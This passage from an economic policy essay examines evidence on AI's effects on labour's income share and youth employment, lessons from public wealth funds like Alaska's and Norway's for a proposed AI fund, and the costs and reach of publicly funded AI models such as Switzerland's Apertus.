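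A Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, reported by Genre and Parpais in early 2026, gives an early hint of where the savings might go. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. They expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderate loss of jobs, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, their owners will keep much of the gain, at least for a while. But firms tend to underestimate how much competition will force them to cut prices.

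### Labour's share in 2026

American workers received 52.7% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. The Bureau's figure is higher partly because it counts some of self-employed people's earnings as labour income.

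Both records are real, but AI can't be the main cause. Labour's share has been falling since about 2000, two decades before ChatGPT, and economists blame globalisation, weaker unions, dominant firms and older kinds of automation in varying proportions. Labour's share fell by only 0.1 percentage points from the second quarter, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8%.

Productivity growth also looks fairly ordinary. Output per hour rose 2.4% over the year and has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, against a long-run average of 2.2%. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Ordinary productivity growth doesn't completely rule out an effect of AI on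 wages, because automation can cut wages without adding much output.

Slow pay growth is a better reason for concern. Real hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the same year, much less than productivity. If that gap lasted ten years, and consumer prices rose in line with the prices firms charge, labour's share of income would fall to roughly 45%. That would be a very large shift, and it wouldn't require full automation.

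### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, ranked occupations by how much of their work AI can do and compared employment by age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

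Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper.

Critics of an earlier version of the paper offered other causes, and economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, Fortune reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But they don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

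Studies elsewhere find something similar on a smaller scale, or nothing clear:

- **France.** Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people are leaving their jobs too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from employment at other firms.
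- **Sweden.** Researchers used records of the entire workforce up to June 2025 and compared jobs within the same employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6.5% in exposed occupations relative to others, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

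There is also evidence that companies grow after they adopt AI. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that employment and sales rose at French firms after adoption, although employment fell where firms used AI for administrative work. A growing firm may be taking customers from its rivals, so this doesn't show that total employment rises.

The Canadian result is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the whole American gap, because it suggests that a weak market for beginners explains some of it. The American and Swedish studies both compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, which removes much of the effect of a weak market. AI is probably making it harder for young people to start in some office jobs. That is serious for them, but it is not yet evidence that income is shifting from labour to capital, because base pay has hardly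 changed and part of what firms save on beginners may be going to experienced staff.

### What would settle the matter

Over the next five years or so, a few measurements should separate the forecasts:

| Measurement | Would support the worry | Would weaken it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US business output | Falls by about a point a year, through good years and bad | Levels off | 52.7%, a record low |
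| Real hourly pay | Falls, or stays far behind productivity | Catches up | Up 0.7% in a year, against 2.4% for productivity |
| Return on capital while investment booms | Stays high | Drops as machines become plentiful | Too early to judge |
| The jobs gap | Spreads to workers in their thirties and forties | Closes as today's beginners gain experience | 19% at ages 22–25, none for experienced workers |
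| Bottom half's share of stocks and funds | Stays near 1% | Rises | 1.1% |

The return on capital is the most informative of these and gets the least attention. If companies invest trillions in machines and the return does not fall while labour's share does, machines are replacing people easily, as in the lower rows of the first table. If the return drops, the old correction still works. Economists would have to separate ordinary returns from rents to interpret it properly. High profits would point to rents if they were concentrated in two or three chipmakers and model developers, but not if they were spread across thousands of firms that merely use AI.

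Trammell's forecast depends on whether capital can reproduce itself, which he discusses in an interview with Forethought. One way to check would be to calculate what share of the cost of a new robot or data centre goes to wages, including the wages paid to make its parts. If that share fell towards zero, labour would no longer limit how fast machines could produce more machines. No statistical office publishes this figure regularly, but existing tables of what industries buy from one another would allow a rough estimate.

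Data from a single quarter is weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of the past year's productivity growth from 2.1% to 2.4%, and a recession alone can move labour's share of income by more than AI has so far. The jobs gap may provide the earliest answer, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update it every month, and the people who were 22 when ChatGPT appeared will turn 30 in 2030.

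## What Alaska, Norway and other public wealth funds show

If income keeps moving from wages to capital, people who own no shares will need some other claim on that income. Several governments already hold shares on their citizens' behalf, and some have built up very large funds and kept them for decades. Paying the money out steadily has proved harder. None of the well-run funds has invested everything in one young industry.

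### How Alaska's dividend became a yearly argument

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million, according to Jones and Marinescu's *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties would go into a permanent fund. Legislators may spend the fund's earnings, but not the money the state pays in.

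That protection has worked. The fund held $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). It had earned $114.5 billion since 1977, of which $51.4 billion had gone to dividends and state services and $63.1 billion was still in the fund. So only about $23 billion of the fund's balance is money the state paid in, mostly from oil.

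The yearly dividend began in 1982. The first plan would have paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, and everyone who qualifies has received the same amount since. The legislature wrote a formula into law:

dividend = ½ × 21% × (the fund's realised income over five years) ÷ (number of recipients).

Realised income means interest, dividends, rent and profits on assets the fund has sold. If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, $2.1 billion would go to dividends, and 640,000 recipients would get about $3,280 each. Adding up five years of income keeps one bad year from sharply reducing the payment.

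The state followed this formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. Oil prices had collapsed, and Alaska had no income tax or state sales tax to make up for the lost revenue. The state's supreme court ruled a year later that the formula doesn't bind legislators, who have to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. Since 2018, a single yearly draw, now 5% of the fund's average value over five years, has had to cover both dividends and public services, so a larger dividend leaves less for services such as schools and police. The formula is still in state law, but the legislature doesn't follow it.

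| Year | Payment per person | Of which energy relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026), although the fund was close to its record size. Dividends cost about $685 million that year, or 0.8% of the fund, while the fund paid for 50–60% of state operations (Juneau Empire, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). Alaskans still get the money, but mostly as services and low taxes. Smaller dividends hurt poorer families most, because a cut of $1,000 per person takes a larger share of their income.

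The Juneau Empire also reports that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The table is consistent with this, but oil prices were also unusually high in 2022 and 2026, so lawmakers had more money to distribute.

Supporters of an AI dividend often expect voters to defend a cheque that everyone receives, and Alaska's experience partly supports them. Alaskans defended their fund, and the dividend has survived for 44 years, but they failed to prevent cuts to the dividend once the state needed the money for something else.

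### What the dividend did to work and poverty

Nearly everyone in Alaska gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with a group of Alaskans who don't get it. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu instead compared Alaska with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen to match Alaska before the dividend began in 1982. For employment, they combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. In the five years before the first dividend, the share of people aged 16 and over who had jobs was 63.9% in both Alaska and the synthetic control.

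From 1982 to 2014, employment rates in Alaska and the comparison group stayed close, with Alaska's higher by an average of 0.1 percentage points. To see what chance could produce, Jones and Marinescu ran the same comparison 1,836 times on other states and years, and 94% of these comparisons gave a larger gap. But the share of Alaskans in part-time jobs rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, and only 2% of the comparisons gave a gap that big. Most of the rise seems to have been among married women.

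Unearned income usually leads people to work a little less. Based on a study of lottery winners, Alaska's dividend should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients spent much of the dividend locally, which created jobs and offset the fall. That explanation is plausible, but they tested it only indirectly.

The true effect on employment could lie anywhere from a drop of 3 points to a rise of 3.3, so the result rules out a collapse more firmly than a modest fall. Alaska also had an oil boom in the early 1980s, which no mixture of Utah and Minnesota can fully reproduce. The average family received about $3,900 a year, too little to live on in Alaska, so the study, like the basic income trials, provides little evidence about a payment meant to replace wages.

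Research on poverty has found clearer benefits. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year, about 2–3% of the population. In 2018 Berman found that it had reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from about 28% to 22%. These estimates subtract the dividend from people's incomes and assume that nobody would have earned more without it, which is a fair approximation given how little employment changed. However, the effect shrinks with the payment. In 2025 a family of four received $4,000, about a tenth of the federal poverty guideline for Alaska, so the dividend could lift a family out of poverty only if its income was already close to the guideline.

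### Norway's savings

Norway's fund is much larger and pays no dividend. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.3 trillion, or $400,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The central bank runs the fund through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management. The state has paid oil and gas income into the fund since 1996, but two-thirds of its value in June came from investment returns, according to figures in Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026).

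According to the IMF, Norway's spending rule lets the government use about 3% of the fund's value each year, which is what the fund expects to earn after inflation. If a government spends only that, the next generation inherits the same purchasing power. In its 2026 budget, the government planned to use 579 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund, enough to cover 26.8% of all spending, according to its *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. A revision in the spring lowered the planned withdrawal to 2.7% of the fund. The rule is only a political guideline, yet Norwegian governments have kept to it better than Alaska's legislature has kept to a formula written in law. This is probably partly because Norwegians pay high taxes anyway, so the fund only has to supplement the budget.

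The fund invests entirely outside Norway. This keeps oil money from driving up Norwegian prices and wages, and prevents ministers from using the fund to rescue companies at home. The fund holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. It publishes every holding. In the first half of 2026 it voted on about 76,000 proposals at shareholder meetings, but it rarely decides the outcome because it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

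Norway has become one of the largest public owners of AI companies without any special AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple were its wealth fund's three biggest holdings in June. Technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares, or about 23% of the whole fund. Those technology holdings are worth roughly $95,000 per Norwegian, more than four times the $20,500 per American that Sanders's office estimates his bill would put in a fund. Many of those companies do more than AI, and Norway has a small population and a lot of oil. But it bought its shares from their owners at market prices.

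Technology shares earned 1,065 billion of the 1,753 billion kroner that Norway's fund returned in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). Nine of the ten companies that contributed most, led by Samsung and SK hynix, make chips or chipmaking machines, and the tenth was Alphabet. Its managers did not have to predict in 2016 that memory chips would do well, because the fund already owned small stakes in companies across many industries.

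### Ethics rules and shares too big to sell

Norway's fund can exclude companies for serious ethical breaches, on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. Parliament suspended new exclusions in November 2025 (Bloomberg, *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech*, 2025). The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the rules could have forced the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government (The Irish Times, *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules*, 2025). NYU Stern's *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* argues that a large enough company is now effectively safe from divestment, however it behaves.

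In a report on 15 October 2026, a government committee proposed that the fund try to influence a company before excluding it, and that Norges Bank, instead of the Council, choose between the two. It would also let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons based in allied countries, an idea the Greens called "completely crazy" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The government will decide after a public consultation.

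The objection to the suspension seems right, and it applies even more strongly to an AI fund. Norway could have sold its small stakes with little effect on the companies, but it still changed its rules when the sale looked expensive. A fund that owned half of every AI company could hardly sell at all without crashing the price of its remaining shares, so it would have to rely on its votes.

### A school fund in Texas and a theft in Malaysia

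The Texas Permanent School Fund helps pay for a public service, the state's schools. The legislature started it in 1854 with $2 million from the federal government and later added public land that turned out to hold oil and gas. The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* puts it at $56 billion, about $1,800 per Texan. According to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill, the fund provides nearly $5 billion for the 2026–27 school year. That would be about 9% of the fund, but the state constitution limits the main payout to 6% of average value, so the figure presumably covers a two-year budget. That would make it $2.5 billion a year, or about $450 per public school pupil.

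Texas has a second limit that other funds could copy. Over any ten years, the main payout can't exceed what the fund earned in those years, so payments have to stop after a long slump. But no payout limit can prevent legislators from putting in $100 million less from taxes when the fund sends schools another $100 million. Schools are then no better off, and taxpayers get the gain. Legislators can't divert a dividend this way once it has been paid directly to people.

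The worst case is 1MDB, a development fund that Malaysia set up in 2009. It had almost no savings to invest and borrowed nearly all its money. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it between 2009 and 2015. Some of the money went through a shell company with almost the same name as an Abu Dhabi state firm, and some paid for a yacht and a Hollywood film. About $700 million reached the personal accounts of Najib Razak, the prime minister, who chaired the fund's board of advisers and had to approve its big decisions in writing. The fund replaced auditors who asked awkward questions. Courts convicted Najib in 2020 over a former 1MDB subsidiary and in 2025 in the main case.

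Stealing from a fund of listed AI shares in this way would be difficult, because anyone could look up what it owned and what those shares were worth. Shares in unlisted companies such as OpenAI leave more room for abuse. Under Sanders's bill, the Treasury would value them by the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. The yearly payout would depend on the fund's total value, so an administration that wanted larger cheques before an election could overvalue the unlisted shares.

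### A fund with only AI shares

| Fund | Source of the money | What it holds | Cash for payouts | Size per person | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Royalties on state oil | Shares, bonds, property, private companies | Investment income and asset sales | About $117,000 | Constitution protects the principal, not the dividend |
| Norway | Oil taxes and state stakes in oilfields | 7,000 companies, bonds, property | About 2% of value a year, plus new oil money | About $400,000 | Ordinary law and a spending rule that parties respect |
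| Texas | Public land and its oil | A broad mix | Investment income, royalties and asset sales | About $1,800 | Constitutional limits on the payout |
| 1MDB | Debt | Power plants, land and fictitious investments | Too little to pay its own interest | Less than nothing | The prime minister's approval |
| AI-only fund in Sanders's bill | New shares in existing companies | One industry | About 1% of value a year | About $20,500 | An act that any later Congress can change |

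The main weaknesses of an AI-only fund are low cash income and a lack of diversification. Even Norway's fund received only 443 billion kroner in dividends, interest and rent in 2025, less than the government planned to spend from it in 2026. Norway hasn't had to sell assets to make up the difference, because new oil income still more than covers it. An AI-only fund would have no outside income like this, and AI companies pay out less to shareholders than most companies do.

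In *Stress testing*, Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's wealth fund, models a crash caused by disappointing returns on AI investment. The fund's shares lose 53% of their value and its bonds gain 10%, so the fund as a whole loses 35%. The scenario is deliberately extreme and is not a forecast. A fund that held only AI shares would have no bonds to offset the losses, and its shares would probably fall further than the average share.

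A 60% fall is therefore a reasonable test. The Sanders fund would go from $7 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and a 5% payout from $350 billion to $140 billion. The bill averages the fund's value over the months of a single year, which delays the cut by a few months at most. Alaska averages over five years. The table compares the two methods if prices fall just before the first year and stay down, and the fund sells shares to make every payment:

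| | One-year value | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | $1,020 per person | $1,020 per person |
| Year 1 | $410 | $900 |
| Year 2 | $390 | $770 |
| Year 3 | $370 | $630 |
| Year 4 | $350 | $480 |
| Year 5 | $330 | $330 |
| Left in the fund | $2.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

Averaging gives families time to adjust, but it makes the fund sell the most shares when prices are lowest. In the first year, the fund would pay out 11% of what it had left. If prices then recovered, it would gain about a fifth less than under the one-year method. Prices would have to rise 150% to bring the payment all the way back to its starting level, and even more once the share sales are counted.

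Share prices can take more than a decade to recover from a crash. The Nasdaq index, which is heavy with technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value after March 2000 and took 15 years to regain its peak. The Fulcrum proposes that the United States borrow with ten-year bonds, buy shares and keep the gains, based on the mistaken claim that the main American share indexes have always risen over five to ten years. A fund that had used ten-year bonds to buy the Nasdaq at its 2000 peak would have lost about half its money by the time the bonds fell due.

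Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, worries about the same thing even though the fund invests in 7,000 companies. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*, he told an audience that "fortunes are always lost in the end" and called a lost decade the ultimate test of the fund. A 35% fall in the fund's value would eventually cut the money for Norway's budget by about 9%, while tax revenue would be falling and more people would be claiming benefits.

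The best argument for concentrating a fund in AI shares is Korinek and Lockwood's argument for public shareholdings, that they insure people against falling wages. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but people keep their jobs and can manage without the dividend.

The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but its developers make little profit, as in the bookkeeping example under competition. A fund that owned only AI developers would then be worth little, and the value of one that also held chipmakers would depend on chips staying scarce. A broad fund would also own the companies that use AI to save on wages, so it would protect people against more of the ways AI could affect them.

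### Is oil a fair comparison?

Cameron says that using Norway and Alaska as models for an AI fund is "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole", partly because technology companies pay out little cash.

Oil also differs from AI in that it already belonged to the public in Alaska and Norway, while AI companies' shares already have other owners. Oil companies can't move a field to another country, which let Norway tax their profits at 78% without losing the industry. It also helps that the state refunds the tax value of their losses, which makes the system close to a cash-flow tax. Finally, oil runs out, so a country that sells it to buy shares exchanges a temporary asset for one that can last, whereas an AI company's shares already represent its income for as long as it survives.

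These are strong reasons not to expect Norway's results from a fund that seizes AI shares and keeps them, but much weaker reasons against a fund that receives AI shares or taxes and then diversifies. Norway also began with its wealth in one risky industry, and its main decision was to invest the proceeds elsewhere as they came in. An AI fund could do the same by selling, say, a tenth of its original stake each year and buying the world index.

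The fund would lose its votes as it sold its shares, and for Sanders that would defeat the purpose. Norway deals with this by separating control of companies from saving. The state directly owns two-thirds of Equinor, the national oil company, and the savings fund has no part in running it. A government that wanted a say in AI companies could likewise have one public body hold a voting stake and another handle people's dividends.

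### What a trial would have to measure

No government has run an AI fund, but a small donated stake, like the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered, would be enough for a useful experiment. The fund could keep half of the stake in AI shares and move the other half into a world index on the first day, with the same payout rule for both. After ten years, anyone could see which half had paid people more and which half's payouts had varied more.

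The timing of each half's payouts would be the most important result. If AI shares are good insurance, payouts from the half invested in them should rise in years when labour's share of income or real pay falls. If those payouts fall in the same years, the case for concentration is wrong, however high the average return. Nearly any technology fund looks well designed in a boom, so a trial that ended before a crash would prove very little.

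Researchers would also need to track how the money is used after it leaves the fund. As Texas shows, a payout for schools or benefits may only replace taxes, so they should compare total spending with what the government had previously planned. To learn how the payments affect work and poverty, Congress could start them at different times in different states, with the order set by lottery. This would provide better evidence than Alaska's program, where everyone began in the same year.

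The half-and-half trial can't test how investment responds when the government takes a large share of companies by force. To test that, researchers would have to track start-up funding around the times when a compulsory levy looked likely to pass, and compare companies just below the levy's sales threshold with those just above it.

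## Can publicly funded AI keep up and reach people?

A public wealth fund only has to own companies that other people run, but a government that provides AI has to build it, keep it up to date and get people to use it. Governments have done this with other technologies, and supporters of public AI often cite three.

### GPS, the genome and the web

The US Defense Department launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 to guide its own forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system. In 2000 the government stopped reducing the accuracy of the civilian signal. Taxpayers pay more than $1 billion a year for GPS, and anyone with a receiver can use it without permission. Economists at RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that it had brought American businesses and their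 customers about $1.4 trillion in benefits. The revenue from products and services that use GPS goes to companies such as Garmin, Uber and phone makers.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, mostly from the US government. Its laboratories agreed in 1996 to publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome first and sell access to it. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had restricted with genes that were public from the start. Celera's genes led to 20–30% less research and product development, although the restrictions lasted two years at most. This is unusually direct evidence that openness matters as well as public money. Companies still earn most of the revenue from genetics, especially Illumina, which dominates the market for sequencing machines.

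Since 1954, CERN, the European physics laboratory, has pooled money from its member states, roughly in proportion to their national incomes, to pay for particle accelerators that no company would build. The World Wide Web was a by-product that Tim Berners-Lee proposed there in 1989. CERN gave up all rights to the software in April 1993, a few weeks after the University of Minnesota announced fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system. Developers drifted away from Gopher. Alphabet, which could not exist without the web, now makes an annual profit dozens of times the size of CERN's budget.

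All three worked partly because anyone could build on them without paying or asking permission. They spread the use of a technology very widely but did little to spread the profits, so they are better precedents for making AI cheap than for replacing a bookkeeper's lost income.

AI is also a harder case. GPS and CERN had no private competitor, and the Human Genome Project had about ten times as much money as its private rival, Celera. Language models go out of date faster than gene sequences, since hardly anyone would choose a model from 2023 but a sequence from 2003 is still useful.

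### What Switzerland built

Apertus, the Swiss model that Schneier and Nathan Sanders hold up as an example, comes from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The programme behind it, the Swiss AI Initiative, began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on Alps, a public supercomputer. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports a cash grant of 20 million Swiss francs for the whole initiative for 2025–2028.

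Training the larger of the first version's two models took about 6 million GPU-hours and 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*), a little below the threshold in Senator Sanders's bill. The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. The team had 9 million GPU-hours for the whole project, but the main training runs used only about 2 million of them (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*).

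Apertus is much more open than most models described as open. The team publishes the weights, training data, code and the principles it trains the model to follow. It also leaves out websites whose owners have opted out of AI training, even if an older copy was available.

| Score, % | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion parameters) | OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
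| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

These are the team's own tests, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Gemma scores higher than Apertus, the Swiss model, on knowledge of Switzerland, with less than half the parameters. Openness can't fully explain Apertus's lower scores, because OLMo, from an American nonprofit, also publishes its training data and beats Apertus on three of the other four tests.

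Apertus does best on tasks that companies have little reason to work on. In a blind comparison, bilingual raters gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model 77% for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. They gave EuroLLM, a larger European model, 3.5% and a Mistral model zero.

Its weaknesses matter more for a public service. On short factual questions, the larger model gives a wrong answer about 60% of the time, up from 54% in the first version. It also can't reason step by step and use software tools in the same task, which a shop would need it to do to handle its accounts from start to finish. Xu and colleagues say they did not design its training for agents.

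### Who uses Apertus

People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. But one developer can download a model many times and never use it. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 deployments. Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including migration files that the canton doesn't want to send to a foreign company. Bajour, a Basel newsroom, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. The Zurich agency Liip has tested it for answering citizens' questions but hasn't used it for clients, because the model's answers stray too far from the sources it is given.

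Ordinary people can use Apertus too. Public AI, a nonprofit, offers it through a website, with computing from partners that include Amazon. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that in September the Swiss company Proton made Apertus an option in its assistant, Lumo, for tens of millions of users. That figure counts everyone who could choose Apertus, whether or not they do. The partnership may matter most because users can volunteer feedback. Commercial developers improve their models with feedback from millions of people, and the Apertus team previously had none from real-world use.

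### Lending computers instead of building a model

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. It has no computer or model of its own for the public to use. The National Science Foundation says it has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, with over 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the programme was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent.

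In 2023, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for NAIRR, but the sums since then have been much smaller. NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists the tender for NAIRR's new operations centre as a single award of $35 million, and NSF announced a related $100 million programme of state and regional hubs in August. NAIRR has probably helped many academics who could not afford the chips, but much of what it offers depends on companies continuing to contribute.

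Europe spends far more. EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU and individual countries, has about €7 billion for supercomputers in 2021–2027. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 chips of the kind used in Alps, which has just over 10,000. EuroHPC also runs "AI factories", where start-ups and small companies can get free computing time. EuroLLM came out of this system. Its 22-billion-parameter model trails the larger Apertus on nearly every general test, though raters preferred its translations into Dutch and Turkish to those of the smaller Apertus.

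Public computers can also help build private fortunes. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, for resources and help. Two years later, investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Europeans got the model's weights for free but received no shares in the company. Sieker and colleagues recommend ensuring that fully open projects get time on public computers, which would at least keep more of the results public.

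### Public budgets beside a private computing bill

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. That pays for research and serving customers as well as training. The table shows how long each public budget would last at that rate. The Apertus figure values its 15 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, a rough commercial price, and adds the whole four-year grant.

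| Programme | Cost | Time it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 8 hours |
| Apertus, both versions | About $62 million | 14 hours |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | 22 hours |
| EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | About $8 billion | 10–11 weeks |

Epoch AI estimated that the training run for Grok 4, which Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. The run used roughly 75 times as much computation as training the larger Apertus 1.0 model.

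In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Nathan Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed an American agency about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose budget was $1.65 billion a year. That is less than $5 per American, and would cover 15 days of Anthropic's bill. They called it a rounding error beside the $50 billion that Congress had approved for the chip industry. They were right that the sum is small for the federal budget, but spending on frontier AI has since grown enormously.

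### How far behind is good enough?

A public model doesn't need the same budget as the leaders if it can follow them at a distance. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training leading models rose about 2.4-fold a year up to 2024. Meanwhile, better methods and chips cut the cost of reaching any given level, by perhaps fourfold a year. Together these mean that matching last year's best model costs about a tenth as much as training this year's. If *F* is the cost of a frontier model and *B* is the public budget for training one, then

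years behind ≈ log(*F*/*B*) ÷ log(2.4 × 4).

Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion, which is a guess because companies rarely publish the figure. A public team with $4 million would be 2.4 years behind, one with $40 million would be 1.4 years behind, and one with $400 million would be about five months behind. Each tenfold increase in budget shortens the lag by roughly one year. A team whose budget never grows falls about five months further behind every year.

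The formula favors public teams because it assumes they know the companies' methods and can use the same data. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

A public model that is two years behind the newest ones can be good enough for some jobs and still leave people at a disadvantage in others, where an opponent has a better one. A migration office that needs a letter translated gets the same benefit however good the newest model is. The price of a given ability is falling about 13-fold a year, so many such jobs will soon cost almost nothing. But a tenant in a dispute with a landlord is worse off if the landlord's lawyer has the better model, and a two-year-old security tool may not stop an attacker with a new one.

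CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, quotes one of its leaders as saying that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models". Free models are more awkward competitors. A government could download Gemma, run it on public computers and give citizens a better service than Apertus without training anything.

Running the service would then be the main expense. One commercial host charges €0.70 for every million tokens that the larger Apertus 1.5 model reads and €2.80 for every million it writes. Serving someone who asks ten questions a day, with 1,000 tokens read and 500 written each time, would cost about €8 ($9) a year. Serving all nine million people in Switzerland at that rate would cost about $80 million a year, far more than Apertus spends on training.

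There are still reasons to train a public model. Companies may stop publishing good weights, nobody outside Google can inspect everything Gemma learned from, and Romansh speakers are too few to interest a large company. A country that gave up training would also lose the people who know how to do it. These are good reasons to keep a capable team, but not for citizens to use that team's model when a better free one is available.

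### Letting small donors steer the money

Even a government that never trains a large model has to choose among many smaller public goods, such as datasets, safety tests and software for minority languages. Officials don't know what each is worth to its users. In 2018 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding as a way to find out. People give to the projects they value, and a matching fund tops up each project until its total is

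*F* = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + √*c*<sub>*n*</sub>)²,

where each *c* is one person's gift. One hundred gifts of $1 yield $10,000, of which the matching fund pays $9,900. One gift of $100 yields $100, with no match at all.

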